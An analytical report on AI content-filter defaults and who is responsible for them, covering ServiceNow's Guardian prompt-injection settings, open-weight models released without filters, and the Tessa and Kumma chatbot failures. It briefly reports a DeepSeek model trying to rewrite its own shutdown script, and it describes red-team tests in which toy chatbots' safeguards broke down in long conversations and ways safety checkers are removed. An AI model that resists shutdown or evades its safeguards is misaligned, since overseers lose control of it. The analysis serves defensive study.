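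Nothing in the documentation suggests that Guardian ever switches a customer to blocking automatically. An administrator has to open the logs, judge whether the flags are correct and change the setting. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian analytics* describes a dashboard that shows the share of content Guardian flagged, broken down by skill, and the delay Guardian added. The dashboard can't show which flags were mistakes, so somebody still has to read a sample of the flagged content.

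Suppose Guardian flags 100 of a company's requests as prompt injection in a month, and staff read all 100 and find five real attacks. Blocking would have stopped those five but also interrupted 95 harmless requests, or 19 for each attack. If the company thinks a successful attack is more than 19 times as bad as an unnecessary error message, it should start blocking.

If the log is empty, blocking would have interrupted nobody, so it is a good time to start. The lack of attacks last month is weak evidence that the company won't need blocking next month, particularly if it is about to open its chatbot to the public.

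ServiceNow tells customers to use the logs to find out how often problems occur, and Snyder suggests turning on the filter for offensive content if monitoring reveals a problem. This advice may lead customers to conclude, wrongly, that they can always wait for a problem to appear in the logs before making a filter stricter. Waiting may be acceptable when the problem is a rude summary that one employee sees, but the first prompt injection in the log could be an attack that has already worked.

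A customer that delays can also lose some of the evidence. According to Snyder, Guardian's monitoring draws on a table that keeps 30 days of records. If an administrator looks only once a quarter, most of the flagged conversations may be gone.

ServiceNow's guide to setting up AI agents handles this better. It tells customers to start with logging, run their tests, and use the logs to decide whether to turn on blocking. Teams then make the decision before launch, when they are already reviewing the agent. Test runs contain few real attacks, but they show how much harmless content the filter would block.

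Barnes is more specific about where a customer should end up.

| Situation | Prompt injection | Offensive content |
|---|---|---|
| First setup | Low severity, log only | Low severity, log only |
| Live system that users interact with | Low severity, block | Log only until the review is finished |
| High-security environment | Low severity, block | Low severity, block |

Since "Low" is the strictest level, all of Barnes's settings for prompt injection flag more than ServiceNow's medium default. To match Barnes's settings for a live system, the customer only has to change the severity if Guardian already blocks by default, but has to change the action as well if it only logs. However, Barnes was writing a community post, and ServiceNow's official guides don't recommend a severity level.

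ServiceNow would most naturally publish an official recommendation in its guide to hardening (configuring a system to resist attacks). ServiceNow's *Hardening settings* (2026) explains that the guide lists a default and a recommended value for each setting, much like Microsoft's table for email. ServiceNow also scores each customer daily on how closely their settings match the recommendations.

The guide does cover Guardian for external agents. In ServiceNow's *Enable Guardian for External Agents* (2026), the default and recommended values are both "true". The protection also stays on if the setting is missing. ServiceNow recommends it despite warning that Guardian may block legitimate requests.

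The hardening guide doesn't appear to recommend blocking prompt injection in Now Assist or using a particular severity level. If it doesn't, a customer could leave Guardian in log-only mode indefinitely without losing any points. Adding a recommendation would be an easy way for ServiceNow to get administrators to reconsider, because many of them presumably watch the score already.

Other companies' tools may warn some customers about weak settings. Rencore (2026), whose software checks how organisations have configured their AI products, reports a medium-severity problem if all of a customer's ServiceNow protections are in log-only mode, and a high-severity problem if prompt injection protection is off. Customers have to buy and use such a tool to get these warnings, so the warnings are most likely to reach those who already check their settings.

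Changing the setting has also become easier. ServiceNow's *Guardian settings modifier AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that changes Guardian's settings when an administrator asks in ordinary language. This may help administrators who want to start blocking but haven't yet. It won't help those who don't know that Guardian is only logging, and it makes loosening the filter just as easy.

### The stricter of two settings applies

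Since the 2026 change, customers have been able to configure prompt injection detection for individual skills as well as for the whole system, so they can start blocking in some skills before others. If a skill's setting differs from the system-wide one, Guardian applies the more protective of the two.

A company could therefore turn on blocking for the skill that summarises tickets from outsiders and keep the rest of the system in log-only mode. If that works well, it could turn on blocking for other skills one at a time. In 2025, according to Snyder, customers had to use the same prompt injection setting for every skill.

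The rule also stops one team from weakening a company-wide policy. If the whole system blocks medium-severity attacks, a developer can't switch a single skill to log-only mode. But on Azure, an agent's own guardrail replaces the model's even if the agent's is looser.

Teams can't loosen the filter for their own skills, which makes legitimate exceptions difficult. Suppose a security team uses Now Assist to summarise reports of prompt injection. The reports quote the attacks, so Guardian may keep blocking the summaries. To allow them, an administrator would have to loosen the filter for the whole system and then tighten it again for every other skill.

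ServiceNow's guide also doesn't explain how the rule works when neither setting is stricter in every respect. The whole system might log everything from low severity up, while one skill blocks only high-severity attacks. If Guardian compares the action and the severity separately, it will block even low-severity prompt injection in that skill, which nobody chose. If it compares the two settings as a whole, it needs a way to rank logging more attacks against blocking fewer. An administrator should test such a combination before relying on it.

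## Open-weight models released without the filters their makers recommend

A ServiceNow customer whose filter only logs what it detects can change a setting to make it block. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets only its weights (the numbers that training produced), with no filter to adjust. The maker's recommendation to use one is often a sentence or two in the model card, the document that describes the model. Whoever runs the model decides whether to add a filter.

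Whoever runs an open-weight model may be a company with its own servers, a hobbyist, or a host, which runs the model and sells access to it. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta names seven companies that offer the model through their APIs and four places to download it. Meta doesn't say there whether any of them run a filter. The model also runs on two Mac desktop computers, without a host.

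### What the makers advise

Meta wrote that Llama 4, its previous family of models, was "not designed to be deployed in isolation", according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Meta's card for one of the models, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, names three protections that developers "should deploy", including a separate filter called Llama Guard. Meta's demonstration programs include these protections by default, but developers who download only the weights don't get them.

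Meta's advice for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model from August 2026 that people can run at home, is less specific. *Optime 30B*, posted by arpecious on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces the model's card. Meta "strongly" recommends running Glimmer inside a system with additional guardrails, "as required or appropriate", but doesn't name a filter. It reports testing Glimmer for common uses with filters on prompts and responses, but its list of released files includes no filter. Someone who runs only those files therefore has less protection than the tested system provided.

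Meta trained Glimmer to resist prompt injection, but attacks still succeeded 28.4% of the time on one test, so a filter could help. Attacks on two competing models of similar size succeeded 25.6% and 40.3% of the time. Meta doesn't mention using a filter in that test.

For Muse Spark Open, released in October, Meta emphasises additional safety training, much as Google does for Gemini. Meta's announcement doesn't mention a separate filter.

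OpenAI tells developers in its *gpt-oss model card* that "in some contexts" they will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. OpenAI thus acknowledges that the download comes with less protection than the hosted service, but developers have to judge whether their application is one of those contexts.

OpenAI also publishes two open-weight filter models, called gpt-oss-safeguard. The developer writes a policy, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons, and the filter decides whether a text violates it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the verdicts. Developers therefore determine how strict the filter is when they write the policy and decide what happens to text that violates it. OpenAI warns that the filter can be slow and use a lot of computing power, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils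 new open-weight models for AI safety*.

The French company Mistral took a simpler approach, offering API customers an optional instruction that tells the model to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content". In *Safe Prompt*, Mistral calls the ability to enforce guardrails "crucial" for public-facing applications. But in March 2026, its API reference still listed the default as "false", meaning the instruction was off unless a customer requested it.

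Mistral reports that with the safety instruction on, its models refused every prompt in a set designed to elicit forbidden content. It doesn't say how many prompts it used or how the models did without the instruction, so the test doesn't show how much the instruction helped. Mistral has since deprecated the instruction and recommends a filter instead.

People who run Mistral's models themselves can use a different filter, Shieldstral, which the company released in August 2026. It scores text and images against a policy written in plain language. Customers have to host it themselves, according to Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. Mistral Large 4 is the company's biggest open-weight model, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A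 business that runs the model itself for that reason has to run its own filter too.

Mistral also advertises "built-in guardrails" in Large 4, apparently meaning the model's own tendency to refuse. In Mistral's tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A filter would therefore add much more to some models than to others, at least for this kind of request.

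### DeepSeek with and without its provider's filter

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese. DeepSeek, one of the best-known makers, became famous in January 2025 with its R1 model. In the model card for R1, DeepSeek recommended a temperature (a setting for how varied the answers are) and advised against using a system prompt, but it didn't recommend a filter. DeepSeek's default was therefore no weaker than the card's advice, but someone who followed the card exactly would have run R1 unfiltered.

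Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights don't get those guardrails. This result covers one unusual behaviour in one model, so the difference could be much larger or smaller for ordinary harmful content.

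About a week later, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and releasing its weights. That is sensible if the company's own filters help make the online service safe enough.

### What hosts turn on, and who pays

Mistral's hosted service has a filter called "Custom Guardrails", which the company recommends in *Moderation & Guardrailing*. It runs only if a developer includes it in a request or attaches it to an agent. The developer also sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category of content.

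These guardrails check only what goes into the model, so a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question gets through unless the developer checks answers separately. The examples could also mislead developers. One sets thresholds for sexual content and self-harm and asks Mistral to evaluate the other categories too, but a sample error message further down shows violence and hate at 1.0, the value that disables a category. Developers who copy the example should test whether the other categories work.

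Mistral has been more protective in its own chatbot, Le Chat. When Mistral (2024) released its moderation service, it called such guardrails "critical" and said the same service already moderated Le Chat. Price doesn't seem to be why Mistral makes developers opt in, since LLM Reference's *Mistral Moderation 2603* lists the current moderation model as free.

Cohere, which also publishes the weights of some of its models, turns on a safety mode by default in its API. According to a 2025 version of Cohere's *Safety Modes*, the default mode rejects harmful or illegal suggestions but suits creative and educational uses, while a strict mode avoids all sensitive topics. The API reverts to the default mode whenever a developer supplies documents or tools, even if the developer chose another setting. A school that chose the strict mode for its chatbot could therefore lose it by connecting the chatbot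 to the school handbook.

Cloud companies that host other makers' models also differ in whether they filter them by default. In 2025, Microsoft filtered open-weight models by default when it ran them as a pay-per-use service, but not when customers ran the same models on machines they rented from Azure. On Amazon's Bedrock, customers who wanted a filter had to create a guardrail and apply it to their requests, and Amazon charged separately for the text the guardrail checked. The same Llama model could therefore run with or without a filter, depending on where a customer used it.

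People who run a model themselves also have to provide the hardware for its filter. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a filter with 3 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) that runs on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, more than 300 times as many, so a company that can afford to run that model can easily afford the filter.

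Running a filter is harder on a home computer. Meta compressed Glimmer so that its smallest version takes up about 17 GB and runs on a 24 GB graphics card. The remaining 7 GB has to hold the model's working memory and the parts that process images and speed up its answers. The Shieldstral filter would need about 6 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it would probably not fit without further compression. A home user might have to buy a second card or run the filter on the computer's main processor, which would be slower.

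### The image checker that came with Stable Diffusion

The reference software for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released in August 2022, had a filter that checked every finished image and replaced the ones it flagged. Stability AI, which released the model, told users that the filter was included by default and that they could adjust it.

The checker converted each image into a list of numbers representing its content, compared this with similar lists for 17 forbidden concepts, and flagged the image if it was close enough to any of them. The developers hadn't published the concepts in readable form, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked them out for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). All 17 were about sexual content, so the checker did not screen for violence or gore. A user who knew only that a safety checker was on could easily have expected it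 to cover those too.

The checker was easy to remove because it was ordinary code that ran after the model. In Diffusers, Hugging Face's popular software for running image models, users could turn it off with a single setting. The software then displayed a warning that recommended keeping the checker on for anything open to the public. The checker was on by default, which matched that recommendation.

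This worked only for people whose software included the checker. AUTOMATIC1111's web interface, which many hobbyists preferred because it required no programming, didn't run the checker by default, so its users could generate unfiltered images without deciding to remove anything. There don't appear to be reliable figures on how many people removed the checker themselves and how many used software that left it out.

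### Could makers bundle a filter anyway?

Makers can argue that they can't set a default for software they don't control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that makers lose control of the weights once they publish them. They can't recall a model or force anyone to keep a filter. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that people can often remove safety classifiers from open-weight models, though the effort varies, and can often undo safety training with few resources.

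A bundled filter can't be relied on to stop someone who wants harmful output, because they can delete it from their copy of the model. It can still be worth including for other users. A small business that installs a customer service chatbot has no reason to remove the filter, and if the research on defaults applies here, it may well keep whatever it gets. That business is hardly affected if an attacker deletes the filter from another copy.

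Meta released Glimmer with a small companion model that drafts text for the main model to check, which makes it answer faster. Meta could have included a small filter in the same way, although the two would compete for memory on a 24 GB card.

Getting anyone's software to load the filter is harder. The Hugging Face page from arpecious includes ready-made commands for starting the model in several popular programs, including one that is a single line, but none of them starts a filter. For a developer who copies that line, the default is no filter, regardless of what Meta recommends further down the page. A maker that wanted a filter on by default would have to work with the developers of those programs, or at least put a command that starts both the model and the filter at the top of its own instructions.

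Makers may have more influence over hosts. Meta releases Muse Spark Open under its own licence, which limits some commercial uses, and calls several of the companies that run it "partners". Meta could ask these companies to turn on a filter for new customers and let them turn it off. It would have less influence over companies that host Glimmer, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use and change the model with few conditions. DeepSeek mostly uses the similarly permissive MIT licence.

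A bundled filter would also need a policy and a threshold, and no single choice would suit everyone. For example, a company that uses a model to sort abusive posts needs it to process the kind of text a filter would block. But an unwanted filter is easier to notice than a missing one, as with Gemini's filters, and the company could turn it off.

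## Tessa and the Kumma bear: how responsibility spread after two chatbots failed

The companies behind two chatbots that failed in public could change their systems or switch them off at any time, unlike the makers of open-weight models, who lose control of a model once they release it. One chatbot, Tessa, was for people at risk of eating disorders, and the other speaks through a teddy bear called Kumma. In both cases, outsiders exposed the problem, and the companies disagreed or said little about who should have prevented it.

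### Tessa's move from prewritten to generated answers

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, had offered Tessa as a free resource since February 2022, according to the magazine Entrepreneur. The psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built it with NEDA's funding. The vendor was Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, and it ran Tessa without charge for its customer, NEDA.

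According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version of Tessa that Fitzsimmons-Craft's team tested could only pick from a limited number of prewritten answers. The team chose this design because it thought AI wasn't ready for people with eating disorders. It is stricter than any filter threshold, because the chatbot can't give an answer that nobody wrote in advance.

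Cass loosened this control in 2022. Its founder and chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said a "systems upgrade" that year included a generative AI question-and-answer feature, which let Tessa compose new answers. Neither Cass nor NEDA appears to have said publicly whether a filter checked those answers.

In October 2022, NEDA passed on a complaint from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation. Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over a bag of chips. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it came from a prewritten script and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. If both are right, someone other than the original designers had added to the scripts, so the designers no longer controlled even the prewritten answers.

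Rauws describes a second incident, in early 2023. He says NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that fell outside its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it right away. He gave no details, citing the user's privacy. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know what incident he means. If his account is correct, NEDA had seen Tessa give a bad answer months before the public scandal, though it may not have realised that AI had generated it.

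In March 2023, Thompson told helpline volunteers that NEDA would close the telephone line and expand its use of "AI-assisted technology", including Tessa. She later said that these were separate decisions and that NEDA hadn't meant to suggest a chatbot could offer the same human connection.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa in late May because she had heard about the closure. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day, and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA first dismissed her complaint in a statement it later deleted, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). It announced that it had taken Tessa down less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

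Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people, so a general-purpose filter might have let it through even at the strictest threshold. NEDA needed a rule written for its own users, such as a ban on calorie targets.

### What NEDA and Cass said they had agreed

Rauws says the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract, but Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about the changes and that NEDA would not have approved them. NEDA said in a statement to the news outlet Cheddar that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Thompson said much the same to The Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by Futurism.

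The contract doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check which account is right. Both could be partly true. The contract might have a general clause allowing the vendor to upgrade its software, and the customer might have signed it without realising that an upgrade could replace prewritten answers with generated ones.

There is some evidence that NEDA didn't know. When the dieting advice surfaced, Entrepreneur was still describing Tessa as a chatbot that did not use generative AI, in an article that drew on what Thompson and Fitzsimmons-Craft had told WIRED. But one would expect the same description if someone at NEDA had known and the information never reached Thompson.

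| | Could they change how Tessa answered? | Did they know it could generate answers? | Could they see the harm? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original designers | They wrote the first scripts but apparently had no control over the upgrade | Apparently not | Unclear | Objected afterwards |
| Cass | Yes | Yes | Probably, since it ran the chatbot | Added the feature and, by its own account, fixed an answer that NEDA reported |
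| NEDA | It could ask Cass for changes or withdraw Tessa | It says no, while Cass says the contract covered the change | Through complaints | Passed on a complaint in 2022 and withdrew Tessa in 2023 |
| Users | No | No | Yes | Ostroff and Maxwell complained |

The people who designed the strict version apparently didn't know it had changed. Developers could have missed a similar change when Google pointed a general model name at a version of Gemini whose filters were off by default. But Google had announced the new default, and developers could set their own thresholds. NEDA had no comparable setting, as far as the public accounts show.

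### What PIRG's testers heard from a $99 bear

Kumma, made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default in 2025, so OpenAI was the vendor and FoloToy the integrator. The families who bought the bear were both customers and end users.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys to test for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One couldn't stay online long enough to be tested properly. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence, in brief exchanges and in conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

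On its default model, Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that a child should ask an adult. In short exchanges about mature topics, it tended to offer some information and then change the subject. In longer exchanges, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researchers hadn't mentioned, including role play between teachers and students.

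The researchers raised sexual topics first, sometimes persistently, and acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The test therefore shows what Kumma would discuss, but not how often children heard it.

OpenAI had already described part of the problem in August 2025, when it said publicly that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This clearly matters for a toy that a child talks to all afternoon.

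The other two toys did better. Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket, refused to discuss weapons even late in a long conversation about Norse warriors. Miko 3, a small robot, remembered little or nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it less engaging but also made its conversations less likely to drift. Both had an age setting, which the researchers set to 5, while Kumma had none. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so its toy may run on an OpenAI model too. Murray and colleagues couldn't determine which models either toy used, but the difference between these toys and Kumma suggests that a toy maker can do a lot to restrict a general-purpose model.

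Parents could use a web page to change which model Kumma ran on, but this was a poor substitute for a filter setting. When the researchers switched to a model from Mistral, Kumma explained step by step how to strike a match, though it added that matches were for grown-ups. A parent who switched models for livelier conversation would also have changed the toy's safeguards, much as a ServiceNow customer may change classifiers by changing models.

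OpenAI told PIRG's researchers that its policies require companies that use its models to "keep minors safe". It also said it offers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. The researchers couldn't tell whether toy makers had to use those tools. OpenAI required companies to keep minors safe, but it didn't name a filter or threshold in the reply PIRG describes, so there is no recommended setting to compare with Kumma's.

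### Withdrawal, return and later tests

FoloToy first said it would withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies, as Futurism reported.

Neither step was as clear-cut as it sounded. After the announcement, the news agency AFP found Kumma still on sale for $99 on FoloToy's website. According to the website, the toy now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. By the end of November, FoloToy had announced that it was selling toys again, and Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the models customers could choose for Kumma. Combs (2025) reported the following month that, according to PIRG, FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit.

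FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 when PIRG returned to the subject in 2026, though OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It would be strange to call an open-weight model GPT-5.1, but the suspension wouldn't have prevented FoloToy from using one.

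A new developer account would have been easy to get. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card when PIRG signed up as a developer. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. OpenAI therefore has its own filter, with a threshold that neither parents nor PIRG can see. It doesn't appear to have said whether this filter flagged any of Kumma's conversations before PIRG's report.

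| | Could they make Kumma stricter? | Did they know how strict it was? | Could they see the harm? | What did they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by changing its safeguards or cutting off access | It knew its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but perhaps not what FoloToy had added | Possibly, through its monitoring | Suspended FoloToy after PIRG's report |
| FoloToy | Yes | Presumably | By testing the bear | Suspended sales, audited its toys and changed Kumma |
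| Families | Only by choosing another model | No | Only if a parent listened in | Nothing reported |
| PIRG | No | No | Yes, by testing | Published its results |

In November 2026, PIRG published tests of seven toys. This time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A toy panda from GoLabs and a toy bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers and told the researchers where to find knives. Their safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Alilo had promised a "rigorous" review after failing PIRG's tests a year earlier.

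Kumma's improvement suggests that FoloToy could have prevented much of the problem in 2025. It doesn't prove this, because the models had also improved and the bear may have been running on a different one. But newer models evidently didn't solve the problem for every toy maker.

Retailers then acted too. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that by early December Amazon had gone further, removing toys from at least eight brands and saying that sellers of AI toys needed its approval in advance. eBay had not followed, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026).

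A shop has no access to a toy's filter, so it can only sell the toy or refuse to. The brands Amazon removed included Miko and Curio, whose toys had the stronger safeguards in 2025, although PIRG also had privacy concerns. Shops can still spot some problems without testing the toys. For example, many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age range of 16 to 18 elsewhere on the page.

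### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government, called this kind of situation the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging officials individually, by what each contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused it. The common alternatives are to blame whoever is in charge, who may have had little influence on what happened, or to blame the organisation as a whole, which leaves no particular person answerable.

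In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers, listing many hands as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were that people treat bugs as inevitable, that they are tempted to blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while denying liability for them. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning raises new difficulties with all four barriers.

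Tessa could go off script only because Cass had given it a feature that worked without a script. NEDA told Cheddar that it had taken the chatbot down for using "off-script" language, which makes it sound as if the chatbot had ignored its instructions.

Thompson's officials at least worked for the same government, which could order them to hand over their files. Companies in a supply chain often have only a contract with their immediate supplier or customer. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh wrote about these chains in a 2023 paper on algorithmic accountability. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises their idea that responsibility for a modular AI system falls on many actors instead of a single organisation. It adds that researchers still know relatively little about which companies depend on which. PIRG ran into this problem when it couldn't find out which models the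 toys used.

For a 2023 paper on "dislocated" accountability, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers. Many didn't think it was within their power, or part of their job, to deal with the harms that ethics guidelines asked them to consider. They often saw this as work for someone earlier or later in the chain. Widder and Nafus connect this view to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside.

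OpenAI's dealings with toy makers fit that description fairly well. The company doesn't allow children under 13 to use its models, according to Murray and colleagues, yet it lets other companies put the models in toys for younger children and expects them to make the toys safe. This may be reasonable, because the toy maker knows more about the toy and the children who will use it. But 27 interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and neither OpenAI's engineers nor FoloToy's have described publicly how they thought about Kumma.

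### Did the companies lack information?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the company at the end of a chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep what it knows about the risk confidential, it may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when different companies' parts work together.

The last of these applies to Kumma. OpenAI supplied a model for general use, and FoloToy put it in a bear that presented itself as a child's friend. Neither the model nor the bear was a danger to small children by itself. However, OpenAI had announced the weakness that appears in long conversations three months before PIRG's report, so FoloToy could have learned about it. PIRG also found the problem using only the finished toy, which FoloToy had too.

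The missing information was much simpler in Tessa's case. Cass knew it had added a generative feature, but NEDA says it didn't know about the feature, and one clear email could have informed it.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how poor records along a supply chain create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. For example, a log of who added each scripted answer, and when, would have settled the dispute over Tessa's advice about snacks.

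*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists nine conditions under which "AI accountability cannot be achieved", including responsibility that is spread within an organisation or between several. That is too pessimistic for these two cases. To find out who turned on Tessa's generative feature or who decided that Kumma was ready to sell, investigators would need the contract, the records and some answers from the staff, but they would not need to trace anything through a neural network.

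### Nobody, several companies or the wrong person

People who say that responsibility "fell through the cracks" may mean quite different things.

They may mean that nobody was responsible. That would be true only if everyone involved took reasonable care and still failed to prevent the harm. For example, a filter might miss a new slang term for a drug despite careful testing by the vendor and the integrator. Neither Tessa nor Kumma fits this description. Cass gave users a generative feature that the chatbot's designers had thought unsafe for them, and FoloToy sold a bear with no age setting whose safeguards broke down within an hour of conversation.

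They may also mean that several companies were responsible and each blamed the others. If FoloToy should have tested Kumma in long conversations, that duty doesn't shrink because OpenAI should have asked its developers whether they were making toys. Either company alone could have prevented the sexual conversations, so each can be fully responsible for failing to. This seems to describe Kumma best, although FoloToy had more direct control.

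Having several companies check a product can make it safer, but only if they don't rely on each other too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company catches 80% of serious faults before release. If a vendor, an integrator and a shop all take that much care and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of faults get past all three. If each assumes the other two will do the work and catches only 40%, 21.6% get through, slightly more than the 20% that one careful company would miss.

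A third complaint is that responsibility fell on people who couldn't act on it, most clearly parents. They had no strictness setting for Kumma and no way to find out how FoloToy had tested it. R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's research, said in a statement published by the advocacy group Fairplay that outsiders have "practically no idea" what guardrails AI toys use. Advising parents to supervise their children is sensible, but it doesn't make the parents responsible for a filter they can't see. Children are even less responsible for it. Fairplay's Rachel Franz told NPR it was "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here", as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

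NEDA is a harder case. If its account is true, it had to answer publicly for a feature it didn't know about and would have refused. But it had funded the original design, had known about at least one bad answer since October 2022, and could have had someone test Tessa with difficult questions every month. It also chose to promote the chatbot while closing its helpline, which was a good time to check that Tessa still worked as designed.

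The remedy depends on which complaint is right. If several companies failed, each should be held responsible for its part. If parents lack the means to act, telling them to be more careful achieves little. It would be better to give them a setting or to hold FoloToy and OpenAI to a higher standard.

### Can the companies just write it down?

Companies in other industries often share control over a product's safety. Carmakers, for example, buy brakes from other companies. When the brakes fail, customers usually still expect someone to be responsible, because contracts, standards and inspections settle who has to check what. AI companies could use the same methods. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

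In Tessa's case, this fairly clearly puts most of the responsibility for the dieting advice on Cass, even if the contract allowed the upgrade, because Cass added the feature, knew about it, controlled it and could have left it off. NEDA bears some for not checking, and more if Rauws is right about the incident in early 2023. Fitzsimmons-Craft's team bears little or none, unless it knew about the upgrade.

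Microsoft's conditions for copyright protection show that a vendor can spell out in writing who is responsible for what. OpenAI could similarly require makers of children's toys to use a specific filter and threshold and to test long conversations before launch.

The two cases also show how assigning responsibility in writing can fail. NEDA and Cass had a contract, but they still disagree about whether it allowed generative AI. OpenAI's policy made toy makers responsible for protecting minors, but when PIRG signed up as a developer, OpenAI didn't ask whether it was making a product for minors. The policy had some force, since OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access within days of PIRG's report. But if OpenAI relied on outsiders to find violations, the policy did little for children who used the bear before the report.

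A better contract for Tessa would have covered the most important control, which was limiting the chatbot to answers approved by the clinical team. It could have required Cass to get NEDA's written consent before changing that limit, and to keep a record of every change. NEDA would also have needed the right to test the chatbot after each update, and someone with the time to do it. A small nonprofit that gets its software free may lack the bargaining power to insist on these terms, or the staff to check that they are followed. In that case the contract would again give responsibility to an organisation without the means to act on it, and it would make more sense for Cass to do the testing and send NEDA the results.

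Contracts also bind only the companies that sign them. Families who bought Kumma had no part in whatever FoloToy and OpenAI agreed, and courts would decide whether they could claim compensation from either company. A written division of responsibility would help families more if it were public, because parents could see who was supposed to test the toy and ask for the results before buying it.

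## What vendors, integrators and customers gain from a weak default

If Kumma had refused too many harmless questions, disappointed parents would soon have complained to FoloToy. The bear's sexual conversations became an obvious problem for the company only when PIRG published them. Similarly, people who run into false positives in other companies' filters tend to complain, but a false negative often harms someone else, and the company may never learn of it.

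| Product | If it wrongly blocks something | If it misses something |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's phishing filter | The customer may lose a real invoice, and Microsoft may get a complaint | The customer suffers the attack |
| Gemini API | The developer's application fails, and Google may lose the developer | An end user sees the harmful text, and the developer may lose users |
| Azure's copyright filters | The customer's application withholds a legitimate answer | Microsoft pays if the customer met its conditions, and otherwise the customer pays |
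| ServiceNow's Guardian | An employee gets an error message, and ServiceNow can't charge for the response | The customer or its employee suffers the harm |
| Kumma | A child gets a dull answer, and FoloToy may get a bad review | A child hears the harmful answer, and FoloToy pays if someone finds out |

Only in the copyright case has a vendor promised to pay for misses.

An organisation that sets its email phishing threshold too loosely is itself the victim, so it has a good reason to tighten the setting, whereas a child who talks to Kumma has no setting to change. One would therefore expect customers to correct a weak default more often for email than for a public chatbot, but vendors haven't published the figures needed to test this.

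### Sensible choices that add up to a bad threshold

The table uses the earlier example of a chatbot that receives a million requests, with an invented cost to each party for every harmless request the filter blocks and every harmful one it misses. The last three columns show each party's total cost at each threshold, to the nearest dollar.

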